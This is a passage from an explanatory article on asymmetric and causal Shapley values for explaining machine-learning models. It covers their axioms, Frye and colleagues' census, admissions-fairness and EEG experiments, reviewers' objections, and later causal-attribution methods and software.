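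ASVs keep the other three axioms. They satisfy efficiency because the contributions in any single order add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so their weighted averages over orders do too. They satisfy nullity because a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero in every order, and linearity because each contribution is a difference between two values of $v$.

Game theorists studied asymmetric Shapley values, which they call random-order values or quasivalues, long before the idea was used in machine learning. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits random-order values to Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, and notes that in 1953 Shapley had already considered treating otherwise identical players unequally. Frye and colleagues cite the older literature, though a reviewer wanted them to make clearer how much their work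 draws on it.

They also write that ASVs "uniquely" satisfy the three remaining axioms, which needs correcting because the axioms alone allow negative weights. For example, if the season-first order has a weight of −1 and the temperature-first order a weight of 2, season receives −1 and temperature 5. These still sum to 4, and linearity and nullity also hold. Dehez lists a further axiom, positivity, which excludes such cases by requiring that no player receive a negative share if adding a player never lowers $v$. Even with positivity, a family of values satisfies the axioms. Ordinary Shapley values are fully determined once $v$ is fixed, but an ASV also depends on the weights, which need their own justification.

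### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues propose a simple rule for turning causal knowledge into weights:

$$w(\pi)\propto\begin{cases}1&\text{if every known cause comes before its known effects}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule can use partial causal knowledge, which matters because people rarely have a complete causal graph for data with hundreds of features. Suppose the bicycle model also used humidity, and the analyst knew only that season affects temperature. Three of the six orders put season before temperature, and each would get a weight of one third. If the analyst had no causal knowledge, all six orders would remain and the result would be the ordinary Shapley value. Knowing the full chain of causes would leave a single order.

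Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, call the causes-first choice distal and the opposite choice proximate. They describe a mobile network in which a base station's configuration affects interference, which affects signal quality and, in turn, the user's experience. An engineer looking for the root cause of a fault would put the configuration first, so that it gets credit for everything it helps to predict. Someone who wants to know what the configuration adds once the signal quality is known would put it last.

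*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that causes-first orders behave differently when the outcome causes the features. For example, a model might diagnose a disease that causes inflammation, which in turn causes fever. Inflammation must come before fever in the order, so fever's value is zero if it reveals nothing more about the disease. If a model instead predicts a disease from smoking and the lung damage that smoking causes, smoking comes first. It keeps full credit for what it reveals, even if it is linked to the disease only through the damage, as fever is through inflammation.

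### Sex and income in the census

Frye and colleagues first tried the causes-first rule on a neural network that predicted income from US census data with 84.7% accuracy. They put four features that nothing else in the data could have caused (age, sex, race and native country) ahead of eight later ones, such as education, occupation and marital status. They allowed every order within each group. This crude division leaves only one in 495 of the possible orders.

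Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, both on and off the manifold, but the largest ASV of any feature, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is a lot because the features share only the accuracy above a baseline of about 64%. Its ASV is so much larger because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. The ordinary calculation often adds these features before sex and so attributes the accuracy to them.

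The ASV therefore measures how well sex predicts the model's output, on its own or alongside the other three early features. As with on-manifold values, this does not show that the model uses sex itself. Frye and colleagues also say that moving a feature forward can only raise its value or leave it unchanged. This is true when features repeat each other's information, but not in general, since Kelen and colleagues show that when features are informative only in combination, the last one receives their joint credit.

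### A test for unfair admissions

The second experiment concerns discrimination and reverses the order. It is based on a controversy over 1973 admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Frye and colleagues generated two artificial data sets, each recording applicants' gender, test score, choice of department and admission. In the "fair" data, gender affects admission only through the choice of department. In the "unfair" data, admission also depends on an unrecorded referral, which helps applicants and which two-thirds of men have, compared with a third of women.

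They treated department as a resolving variable and allowed only orders in which it comes before gender. The test score can go anywhere, so three orders remain, each with a weight of one third. Gender's ASV then shows how much accuracy gender adds once the department is known.

| Data | Men admitted | Women admitted | ASV of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 62% | 38% | 0.0002 ± 0.0001 |
| Unfair | 64% | 36% | 0.0105 ± 0.0001 |

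Gender's ASV clearly distinguishes the two cases, but the demographic parity difference would barely do so because the admission gaps are similar, at 24 and 28 percentage points.

The appendix contains an error, however. It gives the chance of admission in the fair data as

$$P(\text{admitted})=\sigma(x_2+2x_3-1)$$

where $x_2$ is the test score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $x_3$ is 1 for the department that 80% of women and 20% of men choose. The text calls this department the more competitive one, but the term $+2x_3$ makes it easier to enter. Averaged over test scores, it admits about 70% of applicants and the other department about 30%. Women's admission rate is then $0.8\times0.70+0.2\times0.30=0.62$ and men's is 0.38, the reverse of the published figures. The formula for the unfair data gives 55% for women and 45% for men. Swapping the two department codes produces the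 published rates for the fair data and comes close for the unfair data, with 66% of men and 34% of women. The mistake is therefore probably in how the appendix codes the departments. It does not undermine the logic of the test, because gender has no effect within a department in the fair data whichever department is harder to enter.

The unfair result is also easy to underestimate, because an ASV of 0.0105 means only about one percentage point of accuracy. The printed formulas imply that men in the unfair data are admitted about 11 percentage points more often than women applying to the same department, and swapping the codes does not change this gap. An auditor could find the gap by comparing admission rates within each department, without any Shapley calculation. The ASV becomes more useful when there are too many resolving variables to compare groups one by one.

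### How unambiguous is the test?

In their abstract, Frye and colleagues promise "an unambiguous test for unfair discrimination". The test is easier to apply than many causal definitions of fairness, because the user needs only a list of sensitive attributes and a list of resolving variables. A regulator or a company's lawyers could write both lists in plain language. But the result depends on which variables are listed as resolving. If department were not listed, the fair data would fail the test, since gender would get credit for predicting department. If the college discouraged women from applying to certain departments, listing department would hide that discrimination. The test is therefore unambiguous only after someone has chosen the resolving variables. Frye and colleagues accept that fairness depends on context and may be a matter of law, company policy or a team's "moral compass".

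A second difficulty is that the test can detect that gender carries information beyond department, but not whether an unrecorded feature legitimately explains this. For example, the referral in the unfair data could be replaced with an advanced mathematics course that the college reasonably takes into account but leaves out of the data. If two-thirds of men and a third of women had taken the course, every number would stay the same and gender would again get 0.0105.

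It can also understate discrimination through recorded features that are on neither list. Suppose that gender affected admission only through a biased test score. With one resolving variable, the score comes after gender in one of the three permitted orders. In the other two, the score comes first and gender adds nothing. Gender's ASV would therefore be a third of what it would be if gender always came before the score. With five resolving variables it would fall to a seventh, because the score would come after gender in only one in seven permitted orders. A user can avoid this by also requiring gender to come before every other non-resolving feature, but the published rule does not include that step.

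### Brain signals and feature selection

In the third experiment, a network predicts whether a person is having a seizure from an electroencephalogram (EEG) recording of one second of the brain's electrical activity, divided into 178 time steps. The dataset contains about 12,000 recordings, and the network is 98.3% accurate. Frye and colleagues added the time steps only in chronological order, so each step's ASV is the accuracy gained by adding it to all the earlier steps. The ASVs fell roughly a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole second.

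Frye and colleagues calculated the ordinary values off the manifold and the ASVs on it, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the order. The order probably explains most of it. Frye and colleagues report that any 25 consecutive steps contain most of the information, so on-manifold values that treat all steps alike should also spread the credit widely. An on-manifold baseline, like the one in their census experiment, would have isolated the effect of the order.

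The concentration of credit in the early steps also provides little information about seizures. A reviewer objected that signs of a seizure might appear at any point in a recording. Frye and colleagues replied that most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a one-second recording is either entirely within a seizure or entirely outside one. This answers the objection, but it also means that the early steps matter only because they come first. If the steps were revealed in reverse order, the last ones would probably get most of the credit.

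Frye and colleagues used the same recordings to connect ASVs with feature selection, the choice of which inputs a model needs. Divide the features into a set $U$ that always comes first and a set $V$ that always comes second. The global ASVs of the first set then satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in U}\Phi^{(w)}(i)=\mathcal A(U)-\mathcal A(\{\})$$

where $\mathcal A(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it knows only the features in $S$. If the model and the on-manifold estimate are both good, $\mathcal A(U)$ should match the accuracy of a new model trained on $U$ alone. The ASVs of $V$ add up to the accuracy that would be lost by dropping those features.

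To check this, the team trained new networks on the first $t$ steps of each recording, with five attempts for each value of $t$. The running total of the ASVs closely followed the new networks' accuracy above the baseline. The running total equals $\mathcal A(U)-\mathcal A(\{\})$ by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the learned on-manifold function is accurate. This is useful because the census and admissions results also rely on a learned function.

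The method is hard to justify for feature selection. One reviewer pointed out that averaging ASVs over a whole data set may take more computation than training a single model on $U$, which gives the answer directly. Retraining could also be avoided by estimating $\mathcal A(U)$ from the value function, without dividing it among the features. Frye and colleagues offered to present feature selection as a property of ASVs instead of a main application, but the published abstract still lists support for it "without the need for model retraining". Another reviewer asked whether ASVs are harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values, and the reply did not address this. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) later took up how to compute ASVs efficiently.

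### The reviewers' main objections

All five reviewers of Frye and colleagues' paper liked the basic idea, and one called it "simple but powerful". Their most persistent complaint was about the direction of the feature ordering. Sex comes first in the census experiment because it influences later features, but gender comes after department in the admissions experiment, even though gender influences department. Frye and colleagues replied that they had reversed the order deliberately, since a test for unresolved discrimination has to measure what gender adds once department is known, and they promised to say so earlier in the paper. The reviewer who had raised the point answered that readers still would not know when or why to use either direction.

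The experiments suggest putting causes first in the ordering to measure how much a feature predicts in total, and accepted intermediate steps first to measure what remains after accounting for them. The direction therefore depends on the user's question, so causal knowledge alone cannot determine the weights.

Another reviewer saw no theoretical argument that reordering features captures causation. Frye and colleagues replied that discovering causes is a job for experts or causal inference, and that ASVs only build existing knowledge into an explanation. They called this step mathematically principled because it preserves three of the four axioms. The reviewer was not persuaded, with good reason. Those axioms hold for every choice of weights, including one that puts the features in alphabetical order, so satisfying them does not show that putting causes first is right.

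The same reviewer asked how the paper fitted with Janzing and colleagues' causal defence of off-manifold values. The reply, stronger this time, was that their defence concerns how a program's inputs cause its output, while ASVs concern how features cause one another in the world.

A fourth reviewer asked what happens if one feature causes another but the model relies on both equally. ASVs would favour the cause, which might misdescribe the model. Frye and colleagues said that ASVs explain something between the model and the data. This is a fair description, but it means a developer cannot tell from ASVs alone which inputs the model relies on.

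The area chair who weighed the reviews of Frye and colleagues' paper reported a "heated discussion". The chair found the distinction between the two kinds of causation helpful, but said the choice between causal and anti-causal orders remained "an unaddressed concern" that made the approach less clear. The chair still leaned towards acceptance, calling the paper "very original and timely", and NeurIPS published it. Faculty called ASVs a "new approach to causal explainability" in its webinar announcement.

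## Causal Shapley values and later work

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues wrote *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) partly in response to Faculty's ASVs, and presented it at the same NeurIPS conference. Like Faculty's researchers, they wanted explanations to reflect cause and effect, but they argued that this doesn't require giving up the symmetry axiom. Their method, causal Shapley values, gives all feature orderings equal weight and changes the value function instead.

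### Observing a feature and setting it

A warm day is evidence of summer, but if someone could heat a whole city in January, the warmth would not change the season. The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, expresses this difference. Writing $do(x)$ means that someone has set a feature to $x$ from outside, which can change the feature's effects but not its causes. The causal value function is

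$$v^{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\,|\,do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

It fills in the unknown features with the values they would tend to have if someone had set the known ones.

In the bicycle example, where season affects temperature, setting either feature gives the same expected output as observing it. The causal Shapley values therefore equal the on-manifold values: 0.5 for season and 3.5 for temperature.

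The two methods give the same result here only because the model does not use season. Suppose instead that the model were $f=x_1+2x_2$, which also uses season, and that a temperature of 2 implied an expected season of 1.

| Known features | On-manifold $v$ | Causal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The on-manifold values are now 1 for season and 4 for temperature, and the causal values are 1.5 and 3.5. The on-manifold calculation gives temperature credit for the information it provides about the season, but the causal calculation does not, because changing the temperature does not change the season.

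### Direct and indirect effects

In the modified model, season matters both because the formula uses it and because it changes the temperature. Heskes and colleagues separate these effects. When feature $i$ joins coalition $S$ and the features in $R$ remain unknown, its contribution is the sum of

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\,|\,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,|\,do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\,|\,do(x_S,x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\,|\,do(x_S)]$$

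The direct effect is the change in output when the model receives the feature's value while the remaining unknown features vary as they did before. The indirect effect is the further change when those features respond to the new value. Season's direct effect is 1 in both orders. Its indirect effect is 1 when season comes first and 0 when the temperature is already set, so it averages 0.5. The two effects add up to season's total of 1.5.

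Off-manifold Shapley values include only a feature's direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that a root cause, such as a genetic marker, then gets no credit for its effects through other features.

### Hidden common causes

The same correlation can have different causes. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea may each worsen the other, or a genetic predisposition may cause both. The table applies the original bicycle figures to any two features, A and B, where the model uses only B. Off-manifold values are always 0 for A and 4 for B, and on-manifold values are always 0.5 and 3.5. The last column combines the causal value function with causes-first orders.

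| Relation between A and B | ASVs | Causal values | Asymmetric causal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 1 and 3 |
| B causes A | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Each affects the other | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 3.5 |

If a hidden cause affects both features, A and B, setting A changes neither B nor the model's output, yet A's ASV is 0.5. An analyst using ASVs can specify only that neither feature comes before the other, which is also true when A and B affect each other. This is a strong objection to interpreting ASVs as causal effects, but it matters less when the aim is to measure what a feature reveals, as in Faculty's admissions test.

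### What the user must supply

Few people could draw a complete causal graph of their data, so Heskes and colleagues use causal chain graphs. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, much as for ASVs. For each group with more than one feature, the user must also say whether the features share a hidden common cause or affect one another.

The program then goes through the groups in order and draws values for the unknown features. Let $U$ be the unknown features in a group, $K$ the known ones, and $P$ the features in earlier groups that influence it. The program draws from

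$$p(x_U\,|\,x_P)\ \text{ for a hidden common cause},\qquad p(x_U\,|\,x_P,x_K)\ \text{ for mutual influence}$$

If the features in a group share a hidden common cause, setting one feature doesn't affect the others, so the program ignores $x_K$. When all features are in one group, a hidden common cause gives off-manifold values and mutual influence gives on-manifold values. ASVs match asymmetric causal values if the features in every group influence each other, so anyone who reads ASVs causally assumes this, perhaps without knowing it.

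The extra input is only one yes-or-no answer per group, but it can be hard to give because a group's features may be related in both ways at once. The method also assumes that no hidden cause connects features in different groups.

### A causal link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues' other objection concerns models in which features matter only in combination. The XOR function outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match. If the features are independent and each answer is equally likely, the average output is 1/2. For an input where the features differ, knowing one leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes last therefore gets the whole 1/2. Ordinary Shapley values average over both orders, so each feature gets 1/4.

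If the analyst now declares that A causes B, although the link has zero strength, the ASVs jump to 0 for A and 1/2 for B. The data and the model are unchanged, but the ASVs now use only the order with A first. The causal values stay at 1/4 each because setting A does not affect B. Heskes and colleagues saw the same jump in neural networks trained on XOR data with links of varying strength, using 100 runs of 100 data points for each strength.

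The jump depends on the interaction between the features. In the bicycle example, weakening the link between season and temperature would shrink season's ASV smoothly towards zero. The objection is therefore most serious for models that rely heavily on interactions, as neural networks often do. An analyst who doubts a link can leave it out of the order, but could not tell from the resulting ASVs that a link they had included was spurious.

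### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues also tested the methods on data about bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a tree-based model on seven features: the number of days since the start of the data, two measures of the time of year, and four measures of the weather. In their causal order, the number of days came first, then the time of year, then the weather. They assumed that the two time-of-year measures shared a hidden common cause and that the weather measures influenced one another.

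"Causal Shapley Values" compares two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, when the temperatures were 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 bike rentals. Such temperatures are rather low for October but high for December. Off-manifold values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. ASVs emphasised season most, while causal values credited both season and temperature.

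Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural, citing theories that people judge causes by comparing events with what would be normal and by imagining several possible scenarios. But they did not test this with users, and the data contain no correct explanation to compare against. ASVs and asymmetric causal values were almost identical here, so the contrast with ordinary causal values came from the choice of feature orders, not from the difference between observing feature values and setting them.

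### When asymmetry may be better

The choice of orders is independent of the choice of value function. Heskes and colleagues allow that asymmetric causal values may be preferable when events have a clear order in time. Some psychological theories hold that people tend to blame the root cause in such cases. In a model of dementia and mild cognitive impairment, asymmetric causal values put more emphasis than symmetric ones on the gene variant APOE4, a known risk factor for the build-up of amyloid beta, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, because they give the gene all the credit for its indirect effect through the protein.

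ASVs can also be more practical than causal Shapley values because they need less causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* applies them to a model that predicts relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. The team knew that genes should come before tumour stage, but they didn't know whether hidden causes linked genes to the patients' other characteristics, as causal Shapley values would have required.

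The team measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. The model scored 0.754 on 169 test patients, where chance would give 0.5.

| Feature | Share of the C-index, ordinary on-manifold values | Share of the C-index, ASVs |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |

Retraining the model without genes lowered the C-index by only 0.023, to 0.731. The team calls this apparent lack of importance misleading, because tumour stage already reflects some of the genes' influence. But a hospital that already knows the tumour stage would still want the 0.023 figure when deciding whether to pay for gene tests. The team also warns against interpreting ASVs causally without further assumptions.

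### Software and computing time

The software package *shapr* now lets R and Python users calculate on-manifold, asymmetric and causal Shapley values, including the asymmetric causal version (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). An earlier package with partial support for ASVs had gone about five years without maintenance, and Heskes and colleagues' code could only model the features as normally distributed.

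The user gives shapr a causal order and, for causal values, says which groups have a hidden common cause. In the Washington data, only 20 of the 128 coalitions respect the causal order, so ASVs need far fewer calculations than ordinary causal values, which use all 128. Jullum and colleagues reran that example and again got nearly the same results from the two asymmetric versions. They left out ordinary causal values, although Heskes and colleagues prefer them.

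*Beyond Shapley* shows that ASVs are sometimes easier to compute than ordinary Shapley values. Suppose one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise unconnected. Computing ordinary on-manifold values is then #P-hard even for models that use a single feature, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. ASVs always reveal the common cause first. The remaining features are then independent, so the calculation can be efficient for models such as decision trees.

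The paper also speeds up the calculation for other tree-shaped causal graphs by grouping together all orders in which the same features precede a given one. In a test network called Child, this reduced 741 billion permitted orders to an average of about 2,003 classes per feature. Averaging over a random sample of 1,000 orders gave a typical error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors for very small values. These savings may not carry over to dense causal graphs, where the number of classes can grow quickly, or to models whose value function is slow to estimate.

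### Errors in the causal order

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, examined how much ASVs depend on the assumed order. They repeated Faculty's census experiment with a similar neural network and 12 features, and compared Faculty's two-group order with a more detailed graph, which included relations an AI system had suggested, such as education coming before occupation. The ASVs changed noticeably, so Faculty's crude division had affected the results.

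They then deleted 12 links from the detailed graph and added 20 others, one at a time. Most changes moved the full set of values by less than 5%, but a few links had a much larger effect. An analyst could use this test to decide which causal assumptions to check most carefully. The test can't identify the right graph, so a stable explanation may still rest on a wrong one.

Lee and colleagues also extended ASVs so that users can make a feature tend to come earlier or later without fixing its position. Delaying age, sex or race reduced their values, while delaying native country, relationship or occupation increased theirs. The value of marital status hardly changed. Faculty's claim that moving a feature earlier never lowers its value therefore fails on the kind of data Faculty used.

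### Newer alternatives and user studies

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They object that ASVs always place a cause before its effects, so the cause gets no credit for working in combination with them, as happens to A in the XOR example. They also object that ordinary causal values include some orders that set an effect to its observed value before its cause, although the effect may have had that value only because of the cause.

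Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, divides credit among the arrows of a causal graph instead of among the features. If A affects the output both directly and through B, it can add A's direct arrow after B's arrow, so A can share the credit for their combined effect. But DAG-SHAP requires a complete causal graph of the features, while ASVs and causal chain graphs were designed for people who don't have one.

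*cc-Shapley* criticises ASVs but also contains a result in their favour. In its main example, a slightly modified form of ASVs correctly gives no credit to an irrelevant feature, while none of the other existing methods discussed there behaves well.

Heskes and colleagues called for user studies to check whether causal explanations meet practitioners' needs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. The analysts in its study rated as clearest a version that draws each unknown feature independently of all other features. People may find simple assumptions easier to follow than realistic ones, though a clear explanation can still be misleading.
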